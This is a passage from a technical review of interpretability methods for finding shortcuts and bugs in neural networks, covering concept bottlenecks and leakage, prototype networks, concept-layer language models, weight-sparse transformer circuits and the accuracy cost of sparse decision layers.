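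Oikarinen and colleagues corrected a real prediction in a similar way. Their ImageNet model had labelled a picture of a strainer as a poke bonnet, a type of hat, and the concept "a hat" had a score of 2.70. Setting this score to zero gave the right answer. The correction applied only to that picture, because the error arose below the concept layer, in a part of the network that is still mostly a black box.

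A unit's name in a label-free model is only as reliable as CLIP, which Zaazou and Thomas found vulnerable to background cues. If CLIP gives pictures of lakes a high score for "webbed feet", the unit will learn to do the same.

### Shortcuts that are not on the list

The bias in the duck example is visible because the concept list includes "a lake" and "trees". A concept bottleneck does not prevent the model from using a shortcut, but it can make the shortcut visible if the list includes a concept for it.

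Many concept lists leave out an object's surroundings. The 112 attributes that Koh and colleagues used describe only the bird. Asking GPT-3 what is commonly seen around a class could supply names for backgrounds, but Oikarinen and colleagues left that question out for their bird model and asked only for important features. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took some of their concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. They used five relations, which cover what a thing has, what it is, what it belongs to, its properties and its material, but not where it usually appears. For other experiments they used a list from a visual dataset that includes settings such as snow. A model with those concepts, trained on photographs in which wine glasses often appear with dining tables, revealed co-occurrence biases of this kind.

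A developer who suspects that the model relies on the background should therefore add words for the background to the list, even though they have nothing to do with the task. Removing such words to make the explanations look more sensible would hide evidence of that reliance. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, say that models that discover their own concepts make shortcuts explicit, whereas standard concept bottlenecks can hide them among other concepts.

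### Concept leakage

The score for a named concept can encode a shortcut that isn't on the concept list. Suppose the list includes "webbed feet" but nothing about water. A bird either has webbed feet or doesn't, but the score can take any value, and the network might give 0.9 to web-footed birds on water and 0.7 to the same birds on land. The final layer can use the difference to infer the background. This is a case of concept leakage, in which a concept score contains more information about the label than the concept itself does.

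Mahinpei and colleagues documented leakage in 2021, and *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) credits Havasi and colleagues with an early remedy. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied post-hoc explanation methods to the concept scores and found that the scores did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

One sign of leakage is that a model is more accurate than the best possible predictor using only the true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by the size of this surplus. For example, if two equally common species have identical concepts, a predictor that uses only the true concepts can be right at most half the time. A model that is right 70% of the time has a surplus of 20 points, and the extra information must have come through the concept scores. A surplus of zero doesn't rule out leakage,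 because errors in the scores could lower the accuracy by as much as leakage raises it.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a measure that applies to one concept at a time. Concept-task leakage compares what the score and the true concept each reveal about the label:

$$\frac{I(\text{score},\text{label})-I(\text{concept},\text{label})}{H(\text{label})}.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and $H$ is the total uncertainty about a quantity. A negative result counts as zero. Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, and webbed feet agree with the label in 80% of each class. The true concept then provides 0.28 bits of information about the label, out of a possible 1 bit. If the "webbed feet" score mostly follows the background and agrees with the label 95% of the time, it provides 0.71 bits, and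 the leakage is about 0.44. (These numbers are invented.)

A companion measure, inter-concept leakage, covers information that the scores of two concepts, A and B, have about each other:

$$\frac{I(\text{score}_A,\text{score}_B)-I(\text{concept}_A,\text{concept}_B)}{\sqrt{H(\text{score}_A)\,H(\text{score}_B)}}.$$

The measure subtracts the information that the true concepts already share, so a real relationship between two concepts doesn't count as leakage. For instance, webbed feet and flat bills often occur together, and the scores should reflect this. Negative results again count as zero.

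These measures can miss a shortcut entirely. If webbed feet themselves agreed with the label 95% of the time, a "webbed feet" score that followed only the water in the background could have the same mutual information with the label, in which case concept-task leakage would be zero. To detect the shortcut, the developer would have to replace the water in some images and check whether the score changes.

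Interventions can also expose leakage. One of Koh and colleagues' X-ray models was trained jointly with very little weight on the concepts ($\lambda=0.01$). Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the final part of the network had learned to use scores that no longer meant what their names suggested.

Longer concept lists make leakage easier. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a straight boundary in the deep features can separate the classes, they will very likely stay separable when every concept vector is replaced with a random one, provided that the number of concepts is on the order of the number of features. That many random combinations preserve almost all the information in the features. High accuracy with a long list is therefore poor evidence that the names mean anything. The label-free ImageNet model has more than twice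 as many concepts as its backbone has features, though its sparse final layer limits how many each class can combine. *Concept Flow Models* proposes splitting the decision into a hierarchy of smaller ones, each with its own concepts, so that far more random concepts would be needed to keep the classes separable.

A common way to reduce leakage is to round each score to yes or no before the final layer uses it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc fix. Rounding removes the difference between 0.9 and 0.7, but eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish 200 species, so a list of 112 can include many wrong answers that still help identify the class.

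*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the scores with a written caption, which a text classifier uses to predict the label. In one test, the researchers added the correct class's top-ranked concept to the caption of each image from the twenty classes that the model misclassified most often. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points, depending on the dataset. Because the researchers used the correct label to choose the added words, the test shows that the classifier responds to the caption, but not that the original captions described the right part of the image.

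Other models deliberately let information bypass the bottleneck. When a concept list is too short for good accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a second linear predictor that uses the deep features directly and corrects the concept-based prediction. The concept weights then no longer show everything the model's predictions depend on. Deleting a spurious concept improved their model less when it had the extra predictor, probably because the predictor still had information about the deleted concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes such bypasses as a direct route for information about the label, but notes that a model built with one can lose much of its accuracy if the bypass is closed.

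### Prototype networks

A prototype network doesn't need a list of concepts. *Birds look like cars* (2025) examines both concept-based and prototype networks and describes them with the same notation. In both, the network turns its features into a vector of concept or prototype scores, which a simple classifier then uses. They differ in where the meaning of each score comes from.

ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced, identifies bird species by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. Its convolutional layers turn an image into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors. Each prototype is a vector of the same length. The network measures the squared distance $d^2$ between the prototype and each of the 49 vectors, and converts each distance into a similarity:

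$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the result finite when the two vectors are identical. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, so a prototype counts only once, no matter how often its pattern occurs. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, these correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

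Chen and colleagues give each class ten prototypes, or 2,000 for the 200 bird species, and train the network in three stages. In the first, they fix the last-layer weights at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between it and every other class. While the network learns to classify, additional loss terms bring at least one patch of every image close to a prototype of the right class and keep the image's patches away from the prototypes of other classes. In the second stage, they replace each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of its class, so every prototype corresponds to part of a real photograph. In the third, they refit the last-layer weights.

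ProtoPNet explains a prediction by showing each training patch beside the region of the new photograph that matches it, with their similarity and the patch's weight. The class score is the sum of each similarity multiplied by its weight. If many training photographs of one species included the same lake and few photographs of other species did, a lake patch would satisfy the training objective well, and a user might see it among the prototypes. Chen and colleagues had little chance of finding such a case, because they used the dataset's bounding boxes to crop their photographs to the bird.

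*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) simplified the scoring. At each position in the grid, it divides a total of 1 among all the prototypes, so that ideally each patch belongs to exactly one. Each prototype's highest value anywhere in the image becomes its presence score, between 0 and 1. A sparse linear layer with no negative weights then computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the presence scores. For example, the presence scores might be 0.9, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 1.0, and a class might have invented weights of 2 for the first prototype, 1.5 for the fifth and 0 for the rest. The sixth prototype is fully present but adds nothing because its weight is 0, so the class's score is $2\times0.9+1.5\times0.8=3.0$.

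Classes can share prototypes, and more than 99% of the weights can be zero, so a user has far fewer patches to inspect than with ProtoPNet. An image with none of the relevant prototypes gets a low score for every class, so the model can decline to answer. Nauta and colleagues cite Wong and colleagues' sparse decision layer as related work. PIP-Net differs mainly by training its features together with the layer instead of freezing them.

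PIP-Net learns its prototypes before it uses any class labels. The first stage makes two altered copies of each image, which a person would still consider similar, and trains the network to assign corresponding patches to the same prototype:

$$L_A=-\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\log\left(z'_{h,w}\cdot z''_{h,w}\right).$$

Here $z'$ and $z''$ are the prototype assignments in the two copies, and $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid. The loss is zero only when both copies assign each patch entirely to the same prototype. A second loss requires each prototype to appear at least once in every batch of images, which prevents the network from assigning every patch to one prototype. Because this stage doesn't use the labels, it can produce prototypes for backgrounds as easily as for objects, and Nauta and colleagues mention sky as one that would occur often. When they then train the whole network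 on the labels, the final layer can give the sky prototype a positive weight if that helps it classify images. A user can see this shortcut as a picture, even if nobody listed sky as a concept beforehand.

### Patches that look alike only to the network

Both models compare patches by their feature vectors, so their similarity scores can differ from how similar the patches look to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showing that specially designed noise or the artefacts of ordinary JPEG compression could mislead ProtoPNet's matching and produce incoherent decisions. The JPEG result is more worrying for debugging because it does not need an attacker. If one class's photographs came from a source with stronger compression, a prototype might respond to the compression while displaying a picture of a bird's head.

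The picture can also mislead readers about location. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) argues that heat maps in earlier prototype networks make a prototype appear to respond to a part of the object when it actually depends on the entire image. Each vector in the 7 × 7 grid comes from many layers of convolution, and each layer brings in information from a wider area. A prototype could therefore depend on the lake behind a bird even if the heat map highlights the bird's head. The paper proposes limiting how much of the image each vector can depend on and mapping prototypes back to pixels more precisely.

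One reply to the similarity objection is to explain the prototypes as well, since users cannot tell from a patch alone what about it matters to the network. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) does this for a trained ProtoPNet. The method adds post-hoc explanations, which prototype networks were supposed to make unnecessary.

With PIP-Net, Nauta and colleagues try to remove the mismatch between similarity in the network's feature space and similarity as people see it during training. They attribute the mismatch to the assumption that images of the same class should have the same prototypes. In their example, the children in a set of cartoons are happy if there is a sun or a dog. A network that needs only one prototype for "happy" could place suns and dogs close together in its feature space, although no person would call them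 similar. PIP-Net's first training stage uses no class labels, so it doesn't push suns and dogs together. Nauta and colleagues report that PIP-Net's prototypes correspond to labelled parts of objects.

That reply has not settled the matter, because *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, says that users often find prototypes in its explanations that lack a clear meaning. A prototype can still expose a fault without being perfectly clear. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) applied the model to X-rays and skin lesions and corrected biases by switching off individual prototypes.

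### Language models with a concept layer

The same idea applies to text. CB-LLM, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, adds a concept bottleneck to a language model. *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a language model that the company Guide Labs trained with a concept layer from the start, using 1.35 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). The company claims that it can trace any token the model generates to the preceding text, human-readable concepts and the training data, and that users can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining.

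Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes the concept layer as a bottleneck that every prediction has to pass through. But the software's documentation also lists a small correction term, "epsilon", which Guide Labs says improves how well the concepts reconstruct the model's internal state. If the correction depends on the input, it could have the same weakness as the bypasses in image models, and its size on a given prediction would matter to anyone looking for bias.

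Many of the concepts also had no name before training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands that the company never explicitly trained the model to learn, including British spelling, typographic errors and broken Unicode characters. These concepts make it more likely that a shortcut nobody anticipated has its own unit. But people have to interpret these units after training, as they do with ordinary deep features.

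Guide Labs argues in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) that capability and interpretability can improve together, based on its own results from models whose training compute spanned three orders of magnitude. The public release of Steerling-8B does not include the training code, so outsiders cannot use it to retrain the model with different concepts.

A forum post about *Steerling-8B* raises a more basic concern, that the model could look interpretable even if its concepts did not cause its decisions. Its author understands the training to include a loss that matches the concept layer's activations to labelled concepts, and worries that this loss could create that appearance. If every prediction passes through the layer, the units must have some effect on the output, but that effect could still fail to match their names, which is concept leakage again. Suppressing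 a concept only tests whether its unit affects the output. To test whether the name is accurate, a developer would have to add the concept to a text or remove it, leave the rest unchanged, and check whether the unit's activation changes.

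## Training a language model with few connections

Concept layers and sparse decision layers simplify only one step of a network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied sparsity to every layer. They trained small weight-sparse transformers, in which each neuron has only a few connections. They expected this to discourage a network from spreading one concept over many neurons, because each extra neuron needs its own connections.

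Other researchers extract circuits from dense models by first translating the models' activity into more readable features. Gao and colleagues object that such a circuit may partly reflect the translation. In a weight-sparse model, a circuit consists of the model's own neurons and weights.

### The training rule

A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each entry in the list is a channel. Every layer reads from some channels and adds its results to others. Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head gives every token a query, a key and a value. The token then receives an average of the values at its own and earlier positions, with the most weight on those whose keys match its query. The neurons in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers combine channels within a single token.

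Gao and colleagues used a design close to GPT-2 but changed the training. After each step of the optimiser, they keep only the largest entries of every weight matrix, by absolute value, and set the rest to zero. For example, if the optimiser produces the weights 0.80, −0.50, 0.10 and 0.02 and the rule allows two, then 0.80 and −0.50 stay and the others become zero. The optimiser still computes updates for the weights at zero, so one of them can return if an update makes it large enough. The developer sets the number of non-zero weights directly, whereas with the elastic net the developer can control it only indirectly, through the strength of the penalty.

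Training starts with a dense model and, over the first half of the run, lowers the number of weights that can be non-zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero at the end. The limit on activations, the values that the units take on a given input, is milder, and about one in four can be non-zero. The training data were 35 billion tokens of Python code generated by OpenAI's GPT-4 models, including 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive code.

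### Isolating a circuit

Even a sparse model has too many connections to read at once, so Gao and colleagues looked for the part that performs a single task. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens in a piece of Python. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to choose between `.add` and `+=` after a variable, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

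A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. To find a small circuit, Gao and colleagues give each node $i$ a mask $m_i$, which is 1 if the circuit includes the node and 0 if not, and replace the node's activation $x_i$ with

$$m_i x_i+(1-m_i)\,\bar{x}_i.$$

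Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average activation over the training data, so a deleted node stays at its average and carries no information about the current input. The search minimises the task error plus a penalty for each node it keeps. A mask that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the search uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.

The search returns the smallest circuit it can find with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. At equal pretraining loss (the error in predicting the next token of ordinary training text), circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks. When Gao and colleagues froze only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network running, performance collapsed.

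### How the model closes a string

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later attention layer, one head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second neuron's output as its value.
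3. The last token has a constant positive query, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its value to the end of the text.
4. A positive value raises the score for a closing double mark, and a negative value raises the score for a single one.

Gao and colleagues checked the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value across the whole training distribution, which barely changed the loss. They also looked at one of the circuit's nodes outside the task. Its value was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. However, they chose this node as a good example and say that others respond to several things.

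The two neurons and two attention channels in the circuit have 41 edges, of which the circuit uses 9. Gao and colleagues think a person could trace the circuit without knowing the task beforehand because there are so few edges. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, choosing the ones that looked simplest, and spent about a working day on each. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

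### Predicting a failure from the bracket-counting circuit

Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a fault before testing for it. The task is to close a Python list with `]` if it is flat and with `]]` if it is nested. In the circuit, an attention channel is active at every opening bracket, one head averages this channel over all the tokens so far, and a second head compares the average with a threshold. If the average is above the threshold, the model outputs `]]`.

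An average is a poor substitute for a count because it also depends on the length of the text. In the invented example below, the channel is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15.

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` (right) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |
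| Flat list after a comment with two unmatched brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | `]]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted two kinds of error from the circuit and then found them in the model. A code comment with unmatched opening brackets made the model close a flat list with two brackets instead of one. Long nested lists made it use only one bracket where two were needed, and the errors varied with the strength of the channel that stores the average. The long lists caused errors in the pruned circuit, the complete sparse model and dense models of similar capability. Studying the sparse model therefore revealed a weakness in ordinary models, although the shared failure does not prove that dense models count brackets in the same way.

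This is useful debugging because a person can read the mechanism, work out which inputs should break it, and run them to confirm the fault. But finding the mechanism depended on having the task first. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their simplified description have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without task-specific data. A developer would therefore need some idea of which behaviour to examine, much as somebody must name the cue before measuring worst-group accuracy.

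### When a pruned circuit misrepresents the model

A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsensical task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

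A second experiment shows how this could mislead someone looking for bias. The prompts were sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the last word should match the gender of the first person. Drori pruned the model using only prompts with one man and one woman, where a circuit can get the right answer either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was right on 89% of such prompts and on 81% of prompts with two people of the same gender, so it cannot have relied on the second rule alone. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these produced circuits that used only the second rule, which fails whenever the two people have the same gender. Someone who examined one of those circuits would have reported a shortcut that did not explain the full model's behaviour.

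Some nodes also changed meaning. For example, one node was positive for men's names in the full model but negative for women's names in the pruned one. Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

The objection applies only partly to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Gao and colleagues froze deleted nodes at their average, while Drori set them to zero. Drori says that using averages might have given more faithful circuits but would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues concede that freezing nodes at their average is also an imperfect test. Their circuits do not fully pass a stricter one, causal scrubbing, which gives each supposedly irrelevant node a value that it takes on some other input. A reply to Drori's post suggests letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to switch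 off, so that a circuit cannot succeed through errors that cancel out by chance. The bracket-counting result is stronger evidence than circuit size, because the prediction concerned new inputs and held for the unpruned model.

### The cost in capability and computing

For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but raises the pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues improved this trade-off by making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant. The wider model had both a lower loss and smaller circuits, because it had more places to put the same number of connections. The researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes this as a challenge.

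Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable capability, for both training and use. This is partly because graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights do not form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues think the software could be improved, but they expect that weight-sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones and consider them unlikely ever to reach the capability of the best models. They hope instead to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and to look for mechanisms that larger models share.

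Limiting the activations instead of the weights may take fewer resources. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a neuron from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on other texts. These predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. When they reduced the number of active neurons from 64 to 8, they had to make the layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant. But the connections between neurons remain dense, so a reader can see which few neurons were active but still has to work out how they influence one another.

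### Bridges to an existing dense model

A developer debugging a model already in use cannot simply replace it with a sparse one, so Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a bridge before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates them back. Training penalises translation errors. It also penalises any difference between the dense model's output and that of a hybrid, which starts in one model and switches to the other at a bridge.

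A person can then find a meaningful channel in the sparse model and change the corresponding pattern in the dense one. If the channel has activation $a$ on the actual input and $a'$ on a counterfactual input, the change to the dense model's activations is

$$\Delta h=s\,(a'-a)\,g,$$

where $g$ is the part of the decoder that belongs to this channel, rescaled to suit the dense model, and $s$ sets the strength between 0 and 1.

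They tried this on two tasks with four-layer models. In the first, they gave the dense model a double-quoted string and moved the channel for quote type towards its single-quote value. The probability of a closing single quote rose steeply. In the second, they changed a channel that distinguishes lines beginning with words such as `while` from lines beginning with `return`, and the probability of a colon rose less steeply.

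Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They chose each channel by hand, and a change in the output shows that the dense model is sensitive to the translated pattern but doesn't prove that it contains the same circuit. One of their proposals is to build a bridged model for a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. This would need less computing than explaining a whole frontier model.

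### Interpreting one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for a method that does not need a task. They sampled non-zero weights from the MLP layers, set them to zero one at a time, and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. For each weight, they showed these passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python rules for when the weight matters. A rule might check whether the current token is "import" or "from".

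To test a rule $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies and calculated how much of the damage this repaired:

$$\text{recovery}(f)=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_{\text{removed}}-L_0}.$$

$L_0$ is the loss of the original model, $L_{\text{removed}}$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies. They then restored the weight only where the rule does not apply, and called the result the inverse. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the "import" or "from" rule had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

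A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 on recovery and at most 0.25 on inverse, and applied to no more than half of the text. The robust test repeated this scoring on ten new text samples and required a reliably high average.

| Model | Weights | Passed on one new sample | Passed the robust test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' Python model | sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model | sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
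| Drori's story model | dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small general model | dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which matches neither column. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on the loss passed the robust test. Most non-zero weights still failed it, partly because the rules are simple. Most rules check a single token, and none can express that a phrase refers to a person or that the text is inside an open string. Such a rule could identify a weight that matters only after the names of certain religious groups, but it would miss one that responds to a group described indirectly. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that a rule describes when a weight matters but doesn't explain what the weight computes.

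### Making a dense model's weights sparse afterwards

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a sparse model from scratch. They take a weight matrix $W$ from a finished dense model and approximate it by the product of two sparse matrices, $A$ and $B$:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert hW-hAB\rVert^2\quad\text{with at most } K \text{ non-zero entries in } A \text{ and } B \text{ together}.$$

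Here $h$ is the input to the matrix on a sample of ordinary text, so the approximation is best for inputs that the model receives. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. Yan and colleagues rank these units by their influence on a task and freeze the rest at their average, as Gao and colleagues do when pruning.

They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2. With the accumulated approximation errors, the model had a loss of 3.90, which fell to 3.44 when they adjusted the non-zero values without adding connections. A model they trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of non-zero weights (26.77 million), had a loss of 3.45. Training it took 2.88 billion tokens, compared with 20.6 million for the decomposition. On two of four tasks, the two models needed circuits of broadly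 similar size. On the other two, removing the sparsely trained model's circuit did little or no harm to its performance, while removing the decomposed model's circuits did harm performance.

The comparison favours the decomposition less than it seems to, because only about 68% of the sparsely trained model's weights were zero, compared with 99.9% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, and its activations were not limited. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one of its matrices. Their units are not always easy to name or independent of one another. Of six highly ranked units in a circuit for comparing numbers, four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and two to syntax or named entities.

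### Algorithmic flaws and social biases

None of these studies reports a social bias or a dataset artefact. The faults Gao and colleagues confirmed are errors in an algorithm for counting brackets. The average behaves somewhat like a spurious cue, since it tracks nesting depth in lists of ordinary length but fails elsewhere. However, it comes from how the model counts, not from any identified misleading pattern in the training data.

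The choice of tasks explains much of this. Python syntax determines the right answer in Gao and colleagues' tasks, so social cues have little chance to affect it. Drori includes tasks with gendered pronouns, as do Yan and colleagues, but both use them to compare circuits and don't test whether gender affects a prediction that should ignore it. A direct test would be to plant a known cue in the training text, as Sagawa and colleagues did with backgrounds in Waterbirds, and ask someone who hadn't been told about the cue to find it in the sparse model.

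## Measuring the accuracy lost and choosing how sparse to go

The regularisation path gives a developer 100 decision layers to choose from. Wong and colleagues compared the layers' accuracy on the held-out tenth of the training data and chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy was no more than 5% lower than the highest. They describe this threshold as illustrative and expect developers to set their own.

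The table compares the chosen layers with the original dense ones on test data. The image networks are ResNet-50s and the text classifiers are versions of BERT, a widely used language model. SST is a set of sentences labelled as positive or negative in sentiment. The last three tasks use Wikipedia comments, and their test sets are balanced so that random guessing scores 50%.

| Task | Dense (%) | Sparse (%) | Change (points) |
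|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.03 | 72.24 | −1.79 |
| Places-10 | 83.30 | 77.40 | −5.90 |
| SST | 91.51 | 90.37 | −1.14 |
| Toxic comments | 83.33 | 82.47 | −0.86 |
| Obscene comments | 80.41 | 77.32 | −3.09 |
| Insults | 72.72 | 77.14 | +4.42 |

Accuracy on Places-10 fell by nearly six points, more than the rule seems to allow. The rule compares layers on the path with one another on validation data, whereas the table compares the chosen layer with the original one on test data. The rule also selects a sparser layer whenever one is within the tolerance, so a large loss may be due more to the tolerance than to the difficulty of the task.

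In Wong and colleagues' fuller results, which cover six kinds of toxicity for each of two BERT models, only one of the twelve selected sparse layers, the one for insults, outperformed its dense counterpart. They nevertheless write that toxic comment classifiers generalise better with a sparse layer. The largest loss was 8.5 points, on threats. On severe toxicity, one model fell from 63.08% to 55.86%, losing more than half of its margin over guessing.

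Even the gain on insults may not come from sparsity. Most of the collected comments are harmless, but only half of the test comments are, so refitting the layer could raise accuracy just by moving the threshold between the two labels. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to compare the sparse layer with a dense layer fitted in the same way.

### Testing a model on its leading features

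A developer could avoid losing accuracy by keeping the dense layer and reading only its largest weights. Lenders similarly tell applicants only the main reasons for a decision. Wong and colleagues tested whether the largest weights describe the model. For each class, they measured accuracy using only the features with the largest weights (ten for images, five for text), then using only the remaining features.

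| Task and layer | All features (%) | Leading features only (%) | Remaining features only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, dense | 74.03 | 58.46 | 55.22 |
| ImageNet, sparse | 72.24 | 69.78 | 10.84 |
| Places-10, dense | 83.30 | 83.60 | 81.20 |
| Places-10, sparse | 77.40 | 77.40 | 10.00 |
| SST, dense | 91.51 | 53.10 | 91.28 |
| SST, sparse | 90.37 | 90.37 | 50.92 |
| Toxic comments, dense | 83.33 | 55.35 | 57.87 |
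| Toxic comments, sparse | 82.47 | 82.33 | 50.00 |

On ImageNet, a list of the dense layer's ten leading features leaves out evidence that is almost as useful as the features listed. The result is more extreme on SST, where the five leading features do little better than guessing and removing them lowers accuracy by only 0.23 points. A person who studied those five would therefore learn almost nothing about how the model classifies sentences.

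The leading features of the dense Places-10 layer are enough for accurate classification on their own, but removing them barely lowers accuracy. If a developer found and deleted a spurious feature among them, the remaining features might supply the same cue.

The leading features describe most of the sparse layers well, but not all. In an ImageNet network trained to resist adversarial changes to its input, the top ten features of the sparse layer reached 45.82% accuracy, compared with 59.99% for the whole layer. In three of the twelve comment tasks, the top five features of the sparse layer scored 50.00%. A model that gives every comment the same label gets that score on a balanced test, so deleting the smaller weights may have left the decision threshold in the wrong place without removing all the useful information. For layers like these, the developer should inspect every feature with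 a non-zero weight.

### Concept bottlenecks compared with ordinary networks

How much accuracy a concept bottleneck appears to lose depends on the baseline. Oikarinen and colleagues compared their label-free model with an ordinary network that had a similarly sparse final layer, fitted by Wong and colleagues' method. The accuracies were similar, and they concluded that the concept layer does not reduce accuracy. The label-free model compares less favourably with a dense network. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) reprints their results for the ordinary networks, and *Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives their results for the label-free model.

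| Dataset | Ordinary network, dense (%) | Ordinary network, sparse (%) | Label-free concept bottleneck (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10 | 58.34 | 65.13 |
| CUB-2011 | 76.70 | 75.96 | 74.31 |
| Places365 | 48.56 | 38.46 | 43.68 |
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.35 | 71.95 |

The concept bottleneck is 2.4 to 5 points less accurate than the dense network. The sparse layer alone lowers accuracy by less than two points on CUB-2011 and ImageNet, where the feature extractor was trained on the same classes, and by 10 to 12 points on Places365 and CIFAR-100, where it was trained on other data. The loss is probably smaller on the first two datasets because training on the classes concentrates the evidence for each class in a few features.

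The concept bottleneck does better than the sparse layer on those two datasets, perhaps because each concept score is a weighted sum of all the deep features. Thirty concepts can therefore include information from all of those features, not just thirty of them.

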